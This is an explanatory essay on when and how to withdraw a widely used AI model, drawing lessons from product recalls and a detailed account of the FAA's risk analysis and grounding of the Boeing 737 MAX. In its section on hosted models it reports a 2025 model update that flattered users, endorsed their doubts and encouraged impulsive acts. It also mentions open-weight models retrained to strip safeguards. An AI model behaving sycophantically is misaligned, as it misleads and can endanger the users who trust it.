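# Withdrawing a Widely Used AI Model: Lessons from Product Recalls and Aircraft Groundings

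## What it means to withdraw a product, and how an AI model differs

Governments regulate many products that can kill people when they go wrong, such as aircraft, cars, medicines and medical devices. Sometimes a danger comes to light only after a product is widely used, and the regulator then has to decide whether to stop people using it. The evidence is usually incomplete, such as two accidents that may share a cause or a cluster of complaints. Waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to the danger, but acting at once takes the product away from people who rely on it, some of whom may be harmed as a result.

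Governments and developers now have to decide whether to withdraw AI models, the large programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. After a model is released, people may discover that it gives dangerous help or behaves in ways that its developer's tests missed. By then, businesses and individuals may have built their work around it. Older industries have dealt with this problem for decades, while the AI industry has only a few years of experience and a handful of cases to learn from.

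### Recall, withdrawal, grounding and rollback

In everyday speech, people use "recall" for almost any removal of a dangerous product. The law does not settle the meaning, because each safety statute covers its own class of goods. To clarify the term, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis reviewed 510 reports, interviewed 25 practitioners and examined ten sets of recall data in *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (2024). They define a recall broadly as anything an organisation does, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, to keep consumer goods out of use when the goods have a safety defect or break a regulation.

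Comparing cases across industries takes somewhat narrower terms:

- A *recall* is action by a manufacturer, ordered or voluntary, to repair, replace or take back a product already in users' hands.
- A *withdrawal* ends the supply of a product. For an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, it means switching off access.
- A *grounding* is an order or decision that every aircraft of a type stop flying until stated conditions are met, as with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.
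- A *rollback* returns a product or service to an earlier version of its software or model.
- A *remedy* is the repair, replacement, refund or software change that ends a recall or grounding.

These actions affect users differently while they wait for the remedy. The owner of a recalled car often keeps driving it until a dealer has the part, but an airline cannot fly a grounded aircraft.

A product can be recalled without being returned to the factory. In 2014 Tesla found that its cars' charging equipment could overheat and start a fire, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, objected to the word "recall" because owners did not have to return their cars. Astvansh and colleagues, however, count a software update as a recall if it fixes a safety defect or a breach of the rules. They also point out that a recall need not involve danger. Volkswagen recalled some 2017 Jettas because the identification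 number on the body did not match the plate near the windscreen.

They think services cannot be recalled. A staff member at the US consumer product safety agency told them that the word "recall" does not apply to aircraft either, because companies rather than individuals buy them. The aircraft exclusion seems doubtful, since their own data include US aircraft recalls. The exclusion of services matters more for AI. Most people use an AI model as a service, so in strict usage a developer withdraws it rather than recalls it.

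### Voluntary action, pressure and formal orders

A manufacturer may withdraw a product on its own initiative, under informal pressure from a regulator, or under a formal order. These categories overlap in practice, since a company that expects an order has good reason to act first.

Astvansh and colleagues found that regulators prefer to influence recalls rather than compel them, even when they have the power to compel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacks that power for drugs, though it can compel recalls of food and medical devices. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, supervised 25,450 recalls between 1966 and December 2021 and classed 21% of them as influenced. The FDA classed only 0.34% of its recalls between October 2002 and October 2020 as mandated or influenced.

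Some of that gap may come from labelling. A recall that a company makes under pressure from the regulator can plausibly still be recorded as voluntary, so readers learn little from the word "voluntary" in a recall notice. They learn more by asking what the regulator could have done if the company had refused. Regulatory leverage is whatever lets a regulator make a manufacturer act: certificates, permits, reporting duties, inspections, court decrees and fines. An agency that can take away a product's permission to operate has much more leverage than one that can only publish a warning.

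Leverage is needed because the manufacturer weighs the costs of a recall differently from the public, counting injuries to customers mainly as legal liability. A 1989 estimate by Bromiley and Marcus, quoted by Astvansh and colleagues, put the direct cost of recalling 1.5 million economy cars at $32.8 million to $52.8 million in 1981 dollars, plus $1 million to $98 million in lost sales.

### Weighing the harm against the disruption

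Suppose a regulator suspects a fault, and the manufacturer needs *T* days to produce a remedy. Leaving the product in use causes an expected harm of *h* × *T*, where *h* is the probability that the fault is real multiplied by the daily harm if it is. Withdrawing the product causes a harm of (*d* + *s*) × *T*, where *d* is the daily disruption to dependent users (the people and organisations whose work, health or safety suffers when the product stops) and *s* is the daily harm from whatever they use instead. If the daily rates stay constant, *T* does not affect the comparison, and withdrawal is the better choice when *h* is greater than *d* + *s*.

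In a hypothetical case, a hundred thousand people with diabetes use the same home glucose meter, and early reports suggest a fault that distorts some readings. The regulator puts the chance that the fault is real at 20% and expects ten serious injuries a day if it is, which gives an expected harm of two serious injuries a day. The manufacturer needs 30 days to fix the meter.

If pharmacies have no other meter to offer, users will have to guess their insulin doses, and the regulator expects this to injure five people a day. If pharmacies can offer a rival meter, the changeover injures 0.5 people a day because some users go without a meter for a while, and the rival's errors injure another 0.3.

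| Decision | Expected injuries per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the meter in use | 2 | 60 |
| Withdraw it, with no substitute | 5 | 150 |
| Withdraw it, with a rival meter available | 0.8 | 24 |

The regulator should withdraw the suspect meter if a substitute is available and leave it in use if not, even though the evidence about the meter is the same in both cases. Withdrawal makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is above a certain threshold, and having the rival meter available lowers that threshold from 50% to 8%.

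In real cases, disruption may fall as users adapt or rise as their stocks run out, and then the length of the wait matters. A warning label or a partial fix may reduce the harm in the meantime. A transition period makes the change less disruptive by giving users some time before they must stop using the product, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger. Adding up the total harm cannot settle whether a decision is fair, because the people who suffer the disruption are often not the people whom the product endangers.

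An AI developer can also restrict a model without withdrawing it completely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several steps a developer can take once a model is in use: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone may call the model, removing features, forbidding certain applications, or shutting the model down. In one scenario, the developer cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. This removes much of the danger while preserving access for the users who would be harmed most by losing it. In another, the developer rejects the same exemption because attackers could break into the exempt accounts and keep using the model.

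They also want developers to arrange fallbacks with customers before anything goes wrong, such as a less capable system or human operators. In the meter example, this would mean stocking the rival meter in advance. They recommend this because a shutdown can break the applications that customers have built on a model, which they think could lead to deaths in some industries. They also worry that a developer that has promised a minimum amount of running time may feel pressure to put a dangerous model back into service, so they suggest writing exceptions into the contract.

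### How a hosted model reaches its users

A language model consists mainly of weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. The servers compute the reply and send it back, so the user never holds a copy of the model.

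The model behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Each involved new training, but the name didn't change. Before launching an update, OpenAI ran a candidate version through sets of test questions, had staff try it by hand, and compared it with the existing version on a small share of users. Once it approved a version, it moved all users to it.

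This arrangement makes rollback quick. On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The test scores and user comparison had looked good, although some staff testers had thought the model felt slightly off. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. In the comparison above, the new prompt lowered *h* before the rollback was complete. The episode lasted less than a week.

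A rollback requires an earlier version without the fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a developer cannot tell whether returning to an earlier version would solve the problem, it may have to pull previous versions too.

A developer that controls the servers can also shut the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model altogether. A developer can shut off access for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did when it disabled Claude Fable 5 under a US government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Car manufacturers cannot deal with a mechanical defect this quickly, because owners ignore recall letters and miss repair appointments. But shutting off a model also disrupts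 every user at once, unless the developer allows a transition period. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutting down or altering a model conflicts with keeping it stable, which scientists need to reproduce one another's results.

Partner companies sometimes host copies of a model themselves, which can limit the developer's ability to switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep careful control of such arrangements. Switching off access also doesn't destroy the weights. Training alone leaves many copies across many chips, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), nobody has a reliable way to prove to an outsider that a developer has deleted them all. This hardly matters for a faulty chatbot, but it would matter a great deal for a model that a government considered too dangerous to run at all.

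### Why published weights cannot come back

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

After publishing an open model, the developer has none of a host's powers over downloaded copies. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers such removals a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Other people also modify the model and pass it on, often across borders. *Open Technical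 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the corrections they list are largely unenforceable against open models.

Users who depend on a model benefit from having their own copy of its weights, because nobody can cut them off from it. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, lists reduced dependence on a few providers as a benefit of open release.

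Open-weight models also affect decisions about hosted ones because they are an obvious substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a customer who loses a hosted model may find something nearly as good, which lowers *d*. But safeguards are much easier to strip from an open model, which can raise *s*. If a regulator acts because criminals are misusing a hosted model, those criminals have the strongest reason to switch to an open one, and the withdrawal may achieve less than the simple comparison suggests.

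### Galactica and early ideas of an AI recall

Earlier writing on "AI recall" had only small cases to discuss. It often cited Galactica, a language model for scientific text that Meta launched in November 2022 with a public online demo. The model produced plausible falsehoods, critics objected loudly, and Meta switched the demo off after three days. In an account that Willison (2023) reproduced, a member of the development team later blamed an overstretched group of eight people, who had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has not had the further training that shapes an assistant's behaviour.

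Meta withdrew only the hosted demo of Galactica, which is less than the word "recall" implies. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* quoted a statement in which Meta said that it had "paused the demo" and that the models remained available to researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted that anyone could still use the model's code.

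Galactica also had almost no users who depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft pulled after 16 hours, and observed that neither lasted long enough for other products to rely on it. They expected companies to become less willing to pull a model once many applications ran on it. An essay from the Carnegie Council, which called for a recall of large language models, described taking them down as a "simple and cheap task" for three companies that were making no money from the software at the time. When a withdrawal causes so little disruption, almost any credible harm justifies it, so Galactica offers little guidance for withdrawing a product that people cannot easily do without.

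## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019: why it kept flying after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in March 2017, could have grounded it but instead told airlines how pilots should handle the fault and let Boeing work on a repair. Five weeks after the crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes would follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. Airlines kept flying the MAX until a second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later.

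The FAA used its standard method when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, though the decision looks reckless in hindsight. As far as the calculation can be reconstructed, it allowed months for a repair, but it relied on a faulty assumption about how pilots would react.

### MCAS and the single sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some extreme manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor near the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the sensor reported a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

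MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring it back up, but MCAS would keep pushing it down while the false reading lasted. To stop this, they had to recognise what was happening and switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser.

In June 2016, some Boeing engineers discussed how a false sensor reading would affect MCAS and questioned whether pilots would struggle if the system activated repeatedly, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Their colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Boeing also redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more authority over the aircraft, and acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated several tests after the redesign. The committee's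 Democratic staff, who wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, blame both Boeing and the FAA.

### The directive of 7 November 2018

After an accident, the FAA first makes a quick judgement without detailed numbers. If the danger looks urgent, it can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, and do the full analysis later. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had some figures before it issued the directive. The analysis that projected about 15 more crashes came later, but the FAA told FlightGlobal that its board for reviewing safety concerns had used other risk analyses to support the directive.

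On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what crews should do when the angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings. The next day, the FAA warned in a directive that a faulty sensor could cause the stabiliser to pitch the nose down, and required airlines to make pilots aware of the recovery procedure. As FlightGlobal reported, the directive did not mention MCAS. The House committee found that the FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from an earlier draft.

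The directive was an interim measure that changed nothing on the aircraft. It could work only if pilots recognised the fault and responded correctly.

On 3 December the FAA finished the risk analysis that projected about 15 more crashes. According to the House committee, citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency did not have a full picture of how MCAS worked until its first detailed review of the system, which began in January 2019. A draft of that review concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. Managers were still commenting on the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the FAA never completed the review.

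### How the FAA calculates risk

Engineers use the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to decide whether a fault in airliners already in service needs a compulsory repair, and how soon. The edition in force in 2018 dated from 2011. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a 2025 draft revision, sets out the full formula, but some of its guidelines are new. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, give the main limits of the 2011 edition in their review, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

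For a fault that strikes at a steady rate, the formula is:

Expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Symbol | Meaning | For the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs per flight hour | How often the sensor gives a false reading that triggers MCAS |
| U | Hours each aircraft flies per day | The airlines' average daily use |
| N | Number of aircraft | The MAX fleet |
| T | Number of days | The period under study |
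| CP | Chance that the fault leads to an accident (conditional probability) | Mainly the chance that the crew fails to recover |
| FIR | Average share of the people on board who die in such an accident (fatal injury ratio) | Close to 1 for a high-speed dive |
| EO | People on board (exposed occupants) | Seats plus crew |

Multiplying the first four terms gives the number of times the fault will occur. Multiplying that by CP gives the number of accidents, and the last two terms convert accidents into deaths. The flawed software was present on every MAX all the time, so it has no separate occurrences to count. For a flaw like this, the FAA has its engineers count another event in the chain, and the natural choice here is the false sensor reading.

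Engineers apply the formula to different periods. They apply it to the fleet's remaining life to help decide whether the FAA should order a repair at all. The 2011 guideline for that decision was 0.02 accidents, with each accident weighted by the share of people on board who die. This limit is so strict that almost any fault that could plausibly bring down an airliner would exceed it.

They then work out how quickly airlines must make the repair. The FAA calls the time until airlines have made it the "control program". Both the 2011 edition and the draft say the fault should cause no more than 3 expected deaths during this period. Even below that limit, the FAA wants the repair made as soon as is reasonably practical.

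The number of days available depends on R90, the number of deaths expected over the next 90 days. The fleet accumulates R90 ÷ 90 expected deaths a day, so it reaches 3 after 270 ÷ R90 days. The FAA's draft gives this as a starting estimate, which engineers then refine, for example to account for a growing fleet. The formula is the 3-death guideline rearranged, so it gives the right starting point for 2018 whether or not the 2011 edition stated it.

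The 2011 edition also sets limits on the risk to an individual passenger. A chance of death above 1 in 10 million per flight hour can justify a repair even if the fleet as a whole is within its limit. Above 1 in a million, the FAA should consider urgent action and airlines should keep passenger flights to a minimum. Above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry commercial passengers for any length of time.

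TARAM therefore estimates *h*, the harm from leaving a product in use, but not *d*, the disruption from withdrawing it, or *s*, the harm from whatever replaces it. The FAA allows for disruption, such as stranded passengers and idle aircraft, without weighing it against expected deaths in the formula. It does so through the 3-death allowance, which gives airlines time to keep flying, and the words "reasonably practical", which cover matters such as parts supply and the timing of regular maintenance.

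### What the projection implied for the fleet in service

The FAA projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) gives the same fleet size. Boeing had not yet built most of these aircraft, so the risk in the winter of 2018 was far smaller than a reader might infer from the 15.4 figure.

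As an illustration, the following calculation scales the projection down, assuming a constant fleet. The FAA may have calculated the 90-day figure in its worksheet differently.

1. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years accumulates 216,000 aircraft-years. With 15.4 crashes, that is one crash per 14,000 aircraft-years.
2. Suppose 400 aircraft are in service, a round number close to the actual fleet in early 2019. In 90 days they accumulate about 99 aircraft-years, which gives 0.007 expected crashes.
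3. The FAA's analysis put total deaths at 2,920.9, a line that Gizmodo quoted, which works out at about 190 per crash. So the 90-day risk is about 1.3 expected deaths.
4. Dividing 270 by 1.3 gives roughly 200 days to repair the fleet.

The 200 days, counted from 3 December, would have ended in late June 2019. The second crash came after 97 days. On these figures, the chance of any crash in those 97 days was about 0.8%.

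Two of the simplifications make the allowance too long. First, the fleet was growing. Boeing was building 52 of the jets a month, according to the House committee, and if airlines had put all of them straight into service, the allowance would have shrunk to about 150 days. Second, an aircraft may not fly for the full 45 years. If the average were 30, the crash rate per aircraft-year would be 50% higher. With both corrections, the allowance falls to about 110 days, which is still longer than the gap before the second crash.

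The projection was about 770 times the FAA's 2011 guideline for ordering a repair, so by that standard the MAX clearly had an unsafe condition. But the FAA uses that guideline only to decide whether to order a repair. The time allowed for the repair depends on the near-term risk, which looked small because the fleet was still small.

The risk to each passenger also looked small. If a MAX made five two-hour flights a day, each person on board had about a 1 in 50 million chance of dying per flight hour under the projection, which is below all three individual limits.

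### The assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope

The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, as committee chairman Peter DeFazio pointed out at a hearing (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). The remaining 1% enters the formula through CP, so if crews failed twice as often, there would be twice as many expected crashes and half as much time to fix the aircraft.

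The table repeats the calculation for 400 aircraft with different rates of crew failure and leaves every other input alone.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected deaths in 90 days | Days until 3 expected deaths | Chance of a crash in 97 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 1.3 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 154 | 13 | 20 | 7% |
| 50% | 770 | 67 | 4 | 32% |

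The guideline would have allowed Boeing less than three weeks at 10% and four days at 50%. Four days is too short to change an airliner's software, so in practice the fleet would have been grounded.

The 1% figure also allows a rough estimate of how often the FAA expected the malfunction to occur. If crew failure was the only step between a malfunction and a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. For 400 aircraft, that is nearly three a year, and the chance of at least one in the 97 days after 3 December was a little over half. So by the FAA's own figures, another malfunction before 10 March was more likely than not, but the crew was unlikely to lose control if it happened.

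There were reasons to doubt that crews would do so well. The directive required airlines to teach a recovery procedure but did not name MCAS, the system that pilots would have to counteract. A false sensor reading can also set off other cockpit warnings, and pilots need time to get over the surprise. The House committee highlighted a ten-second MCAS test scenario that Boeing's test pilot had found "catastrophic". Even so, Boeing proposed in January 2019 that pilots' training on MCAS consist only of written material.

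The accident record also suggests that 1% was much too low. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports industry officials' estimates that the MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when the FAA grounded it. If each plane made five flights a day, the FAA's projection implied about 0.04 per million. The actual rate was about 50 times higher, as expected if about half of all crews failed and the FAA's other inputs were right. The sensor may instead have failed more often than the FAA assumed. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval is about six times the FAA's rate.

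The FAA might have noticed this in December 2018 by using its analysis to "predict" accidents that had already happened, a check the draft now asks its engineers to make. The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then. The FAA's inputs gave less than 0.04 expected crashes for that many flights, but there had already been one. The agency could have answered that the directive had since made crews much more reliable. But unless the Lion Air crash was very bad luck, the directive would have had to make crews at least 25 times more reliable to explain the difference.

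The National Academies note that comparing a risk estimate with operating experience is usually not feasible when a design is new or the fault is rare, and both were true of the MAX in December 2018. A single crash could have been bad luck, but it was still a good reason to rerun the analysis with a higher rate of crew failure and see how much the 200 days shrank.

### The committee's criticism and the FAA's defence

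The House committee made the analysis public at a hearing on 11 December 2019. DeFazio asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the result. He said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a projection, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The committee's final report titled its section on the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety" and called Boeing's and the FAA's responses between the two crashes "woefully inadequate". It also found that both had quickly blamed the Lion Air pilots and were slow to accept how dangerous the design was.

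Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA that August, defended the agency's earlier decision. He accepted that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk", the Marco Eagle reported, but said the FAA had already begun to act, starting with the emergency directive. "Immediate aggressive action was being taken," he told the committee, according to Aerospace America. He told CNBC that the agency had run the analysis to work out how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony to Congress from that May, had described the agency's whole response to the crashes as "fact-based" and "data-driven".

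Boeing also defended the decision, telling FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions and that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the new software was ready. Their agreement is weak evidence if both analyses relied on the same assumption about pilots. A second analysis would have been more useful with a separate estimate of crew performance, obtained, for instance, by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator without telling them what was about to go wrong.

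The FAA had projected the 15 crashes over 45 years, for a fleet more than ten times the size of the one in service, and only if nobody fixed the fault, which Boeing was already working on. Dickson's defence therefore holds up against DeFazio's question, which treats the crashes as though they were imminent. His defence is much weaker on the pilots. The "immediate aggressive action" was a written procedure, and the FAA based its estimate of the remaining risk on the belief that the procedure would work 99% of the time. That figure was the most important in the analysis and seems to have been a guess, so it is generous to call the analysis "data-driven".

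### What the National Academies found

In a review published in 2022, the National Academies considered TARAM's basic structure reasonable, including the chain of events from fault to accident and the multiplication of separate terms. They criticized the inputs and how the FAA uses the results, and several of these criticisms describe what had gone wrong with the MAX.

The National Academies found no mechanism in TARAM for properly assessing how reliable crews are in the circumstances they face. When engineers lack data for a conditional probability, they mostly use their judgement, the National Academies said. The nuclear and space industries have more systematic methods, in which an analyst breaks an operator's response into small tasks, takes an error rate for each from simulators or past operations, and adjusts it for stress, fatigue and training. The National Academies recommended that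 the FAA gather comparable data on flight, cabin and maintenance crews. They also found that TARAM had no documented way to estimate the probability of software errors, which matters for a fault like the one in MCAS.

The FAA's guidance also compared only a single best estimate with each limit. The National Academies want a range around that estimate. If the whole range lies on one side of the limit, the decision is clear. If it straddles the limit, they suggest collecting more data or giving more weight to other safety principles, such as whether the system has a backup. The MAX's range straddled the limit. If Boeing had needed 100 days to install new software, that would have been well within the guideline with 1% of crews failing, but far outside it with 10% failing. The FAA had no firm basis for choosing between those figures, and MCAS had no backup for its sensor.

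Engineers sometimes tested how much the answer changed when they varied an input, but this was optional, and the guidance did not tell them what range to try. The FAA also had no documented process for having independent experts check an analysis. By the time of the review, it had only one recognised expert on the method, because the engineer who first developed it had retired.

The National Academies found that the FAA office in Seattle that oversees Boeing's current airliners decided how urgently to fix a fault based solely on the 90-day risk and the number of days until the fleet reached the guideline. Both depend directly on the estimate of crew failure, which helps explain why that estimate mattered so much. The office also has a manual, issued in 2021, under which a fault counts as unsafe if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe, regardless of the TARAM result. A false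 reading from one MCAS sensor would appear to qualify, but that rule only determines whether a fault is unsafe, not how urgently to fix it.

None of this prevented the FAA from grounding the aircraft. Only the FAA Administrator can make that decision, and TARAM does not bind him. The National Academies note that engineers have no specific threshold for grounding and think they should not have one. The closest is the limit of 1 death per 100,000 flight hours, at which an aircraft should not carry passengers at all, but it would have been little help here. With two-hour flights, two accidents per million flights is about 1 death per million flight hours for each person on board. That is at the threshold for urgent action but only a tenth of the limit. By this rough measure, even the record after the second crash would not have reached the limit. The FAA did run another TARAM analysis on 12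 March 2019, and it told FlightGlobal that this analysis supported the grounding the next day.

In the 2025 draft, the FAA addresses some of these problems. It recommends testing a range of values when an input rests on judgement, and names human reliability as a typical case. It also warns engineers not to inflate their estimates to allow for uncertainty, because exaggerated risks could divert resources from real risks. The handbook's accompanying draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, describes TARAM as one of several factors in a decision.

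The draft also has a stricter guideline for preventing a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, under which the first response should allow no more than 1 expected death instead of 3. For the 400 aircraft in the example, this would have cut the time available from about 200 days to 67, even with the optimistic assumption about pilots. Counted from 3 December 2018, the 67 days would have ended on 8 February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash.

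## Boeing 737 MAX from 2019: the grounding, the return and the FAA's hold on Boeing

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed at 8:44 a.m. on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Within three days, regulators around the world had grounded the MAX. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft and was already reviewing a repair for it, was among the last to act.

### From the crash to the order

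China acted first, ordering its airlines on Monday 11 March to ground all 96 of their MAX 8s, and Indonesia followed, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). The Chinese regulator's reason, quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019), was that the accidents had "some degree of similarity", since both aircraft were newly delivered 737-8s and both had crashed around take-off.

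On the same day, the FAA sent other regulators a notice that allowed the MAX to keep flying. The agency acknowledged outside reports comparing the two crashes, but wrote that nobody had given it data to draw conclusions from. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 59 airlines were then operating 387 MAX aircraft, 74 of them in the United States.

On Tuesday, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries grounded the MAX. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended MAX flights across the EU from 19:00 UTC (3 p.m. in Washington). Three hours later Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding.

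Canada was waiting too. Global News' *Canada grounded Boeing MAX-8s after chance encounter led to new data* draws on nearly 800 pages of internal government documents. In an email of 12 March, a senior official at Transport Canada, the country's regulator, wrote, "Need facts to act and we have no facts." Staff were preparing three speeches for the transport minister, Marc Garneau: one for keeping Canadian airspace open to the MAX, one for admitting it on certain conditions, and one for banning it.

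Two employees of NAV Canada, the non-profit company that runs Canadian air traffic control, learned by chance at a conference in Europe that the satellite company Aireon had tracked the Ethiopian flight. Transport Canada received the data at about 6 a.m. on Wednesday 13 March. By 6:48 an official had compared it with the Lion Air flight and reported similarities, and about five hours later Garneau gave the third speech. He called the similarities "not conclusive" but said they exceeded "a certain threshold in our mind". His safety notice barred commercial passenger flights of the MAX 8 and 9 from landing in, leaving or crossing Canada, according to Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau statement regarding restricting airspace to Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

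That same morning Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, joined an urgent call with Boeing. Boeing's staff showed him the two flight paths laid over each other. They also told him that a flap actuator, part of the mechanism that extends the wing flaps, had been found in the wreckage in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so it could have been active. Bahrami told the House committee's investigators that he walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet."

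The FAA issued the grounding order at 3 p.m., after President Trump had announced it. Boeing supported the decision but maintained that the aircraft was safe.

Elwell used an emergency power, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets the head of the FAA issue an order with immediate effect after determining that an air safety emergency requires one. The order, published as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and barred everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair.

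An airline that disobeyed the order could lose its certificate to operate. The order had no end date and listed no repairs. It would remain in effect until the FAA's head determined that the emergency no longer required it.

### Similarity or data

Two weeks later Elwell defended the delay to a Senate subcommittee. Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019) reports him saying that the United States and Canada may have been last to ground the MAX, but they were "the first countries to ground the aircraft with data". He said officials elsewhere had called the FAA after grounding the MAX to ask what data it had, because they would need it to decide when the aircraft could fly again.

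EASA had acted on less evidence. In its directive to foreign airlines, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), it explained that it could not exclude similar causes for the two crashes. On that standard, a regulator grounds an aircraft until someone rules out the link, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of the link before grounding one.

The FAA did not wait for proof of a shared cause either. In its order, Elwell found only "some similarities" that warranted investigating a possible shared cause. The FAA disagreed with China and Europe mainly about what counted as evidence of similarity. They acted on the circumstances of the crashes, while the FAA wanted a measured flight path and physical evidence from the wreckage.

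Even the flight path may have been available earlier. Aireon's chief executive told PaxEx.Aero that the company had delivered its tracking data to the FAA on Monday 11 March. PaxEx.Aero concluded that the FAA and Transport Canada had made different decisions from the same data. Elwell said, as reported in Gizmodo, that the early track was unreliable and that Aireon refined it on Tuesday night. Both accounts can be right if Canada, which received its data overnight, got the refined version. It is unclear whether that happened, because PaxEx.Aero found no sign from Aireon of a second delivery.

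The FAA also pointed to the clean record of US operators. Elwell (2019), in *The State of Airline Safety*, testified that the agency had searched pilots' safety reports and found none that attributed a problem to MCAS. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* quotes a pilots' union representative at United making a similar point: United's pilots had flown the MAX 9 for 23,000 hours without signs of trouble. But if those flights averaged two hours, there were only about 11,500. Even an aircraft that crashed four times in every million flights would have a more than 95% chance of completing that many without a crash, so United's experience was almost no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

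Whether the FAA should have expected the second MAX crash, in Ethiopia, to be another MCAS crash depended on whether it trusted its own risk analysis from December 2018. That analysis assumed that nearly all crews would recover, which implied that MCAS would add about one fatal crash per 25 million flights. If an ordinary modern airliner has one fatal crash per five million flights, the FAA's estimate meant there was only a 17% chance that the next MAX crash would be an MCAS crash, before anyone looked at the details. If half of crews failed to recover instead, the chance was 91%.

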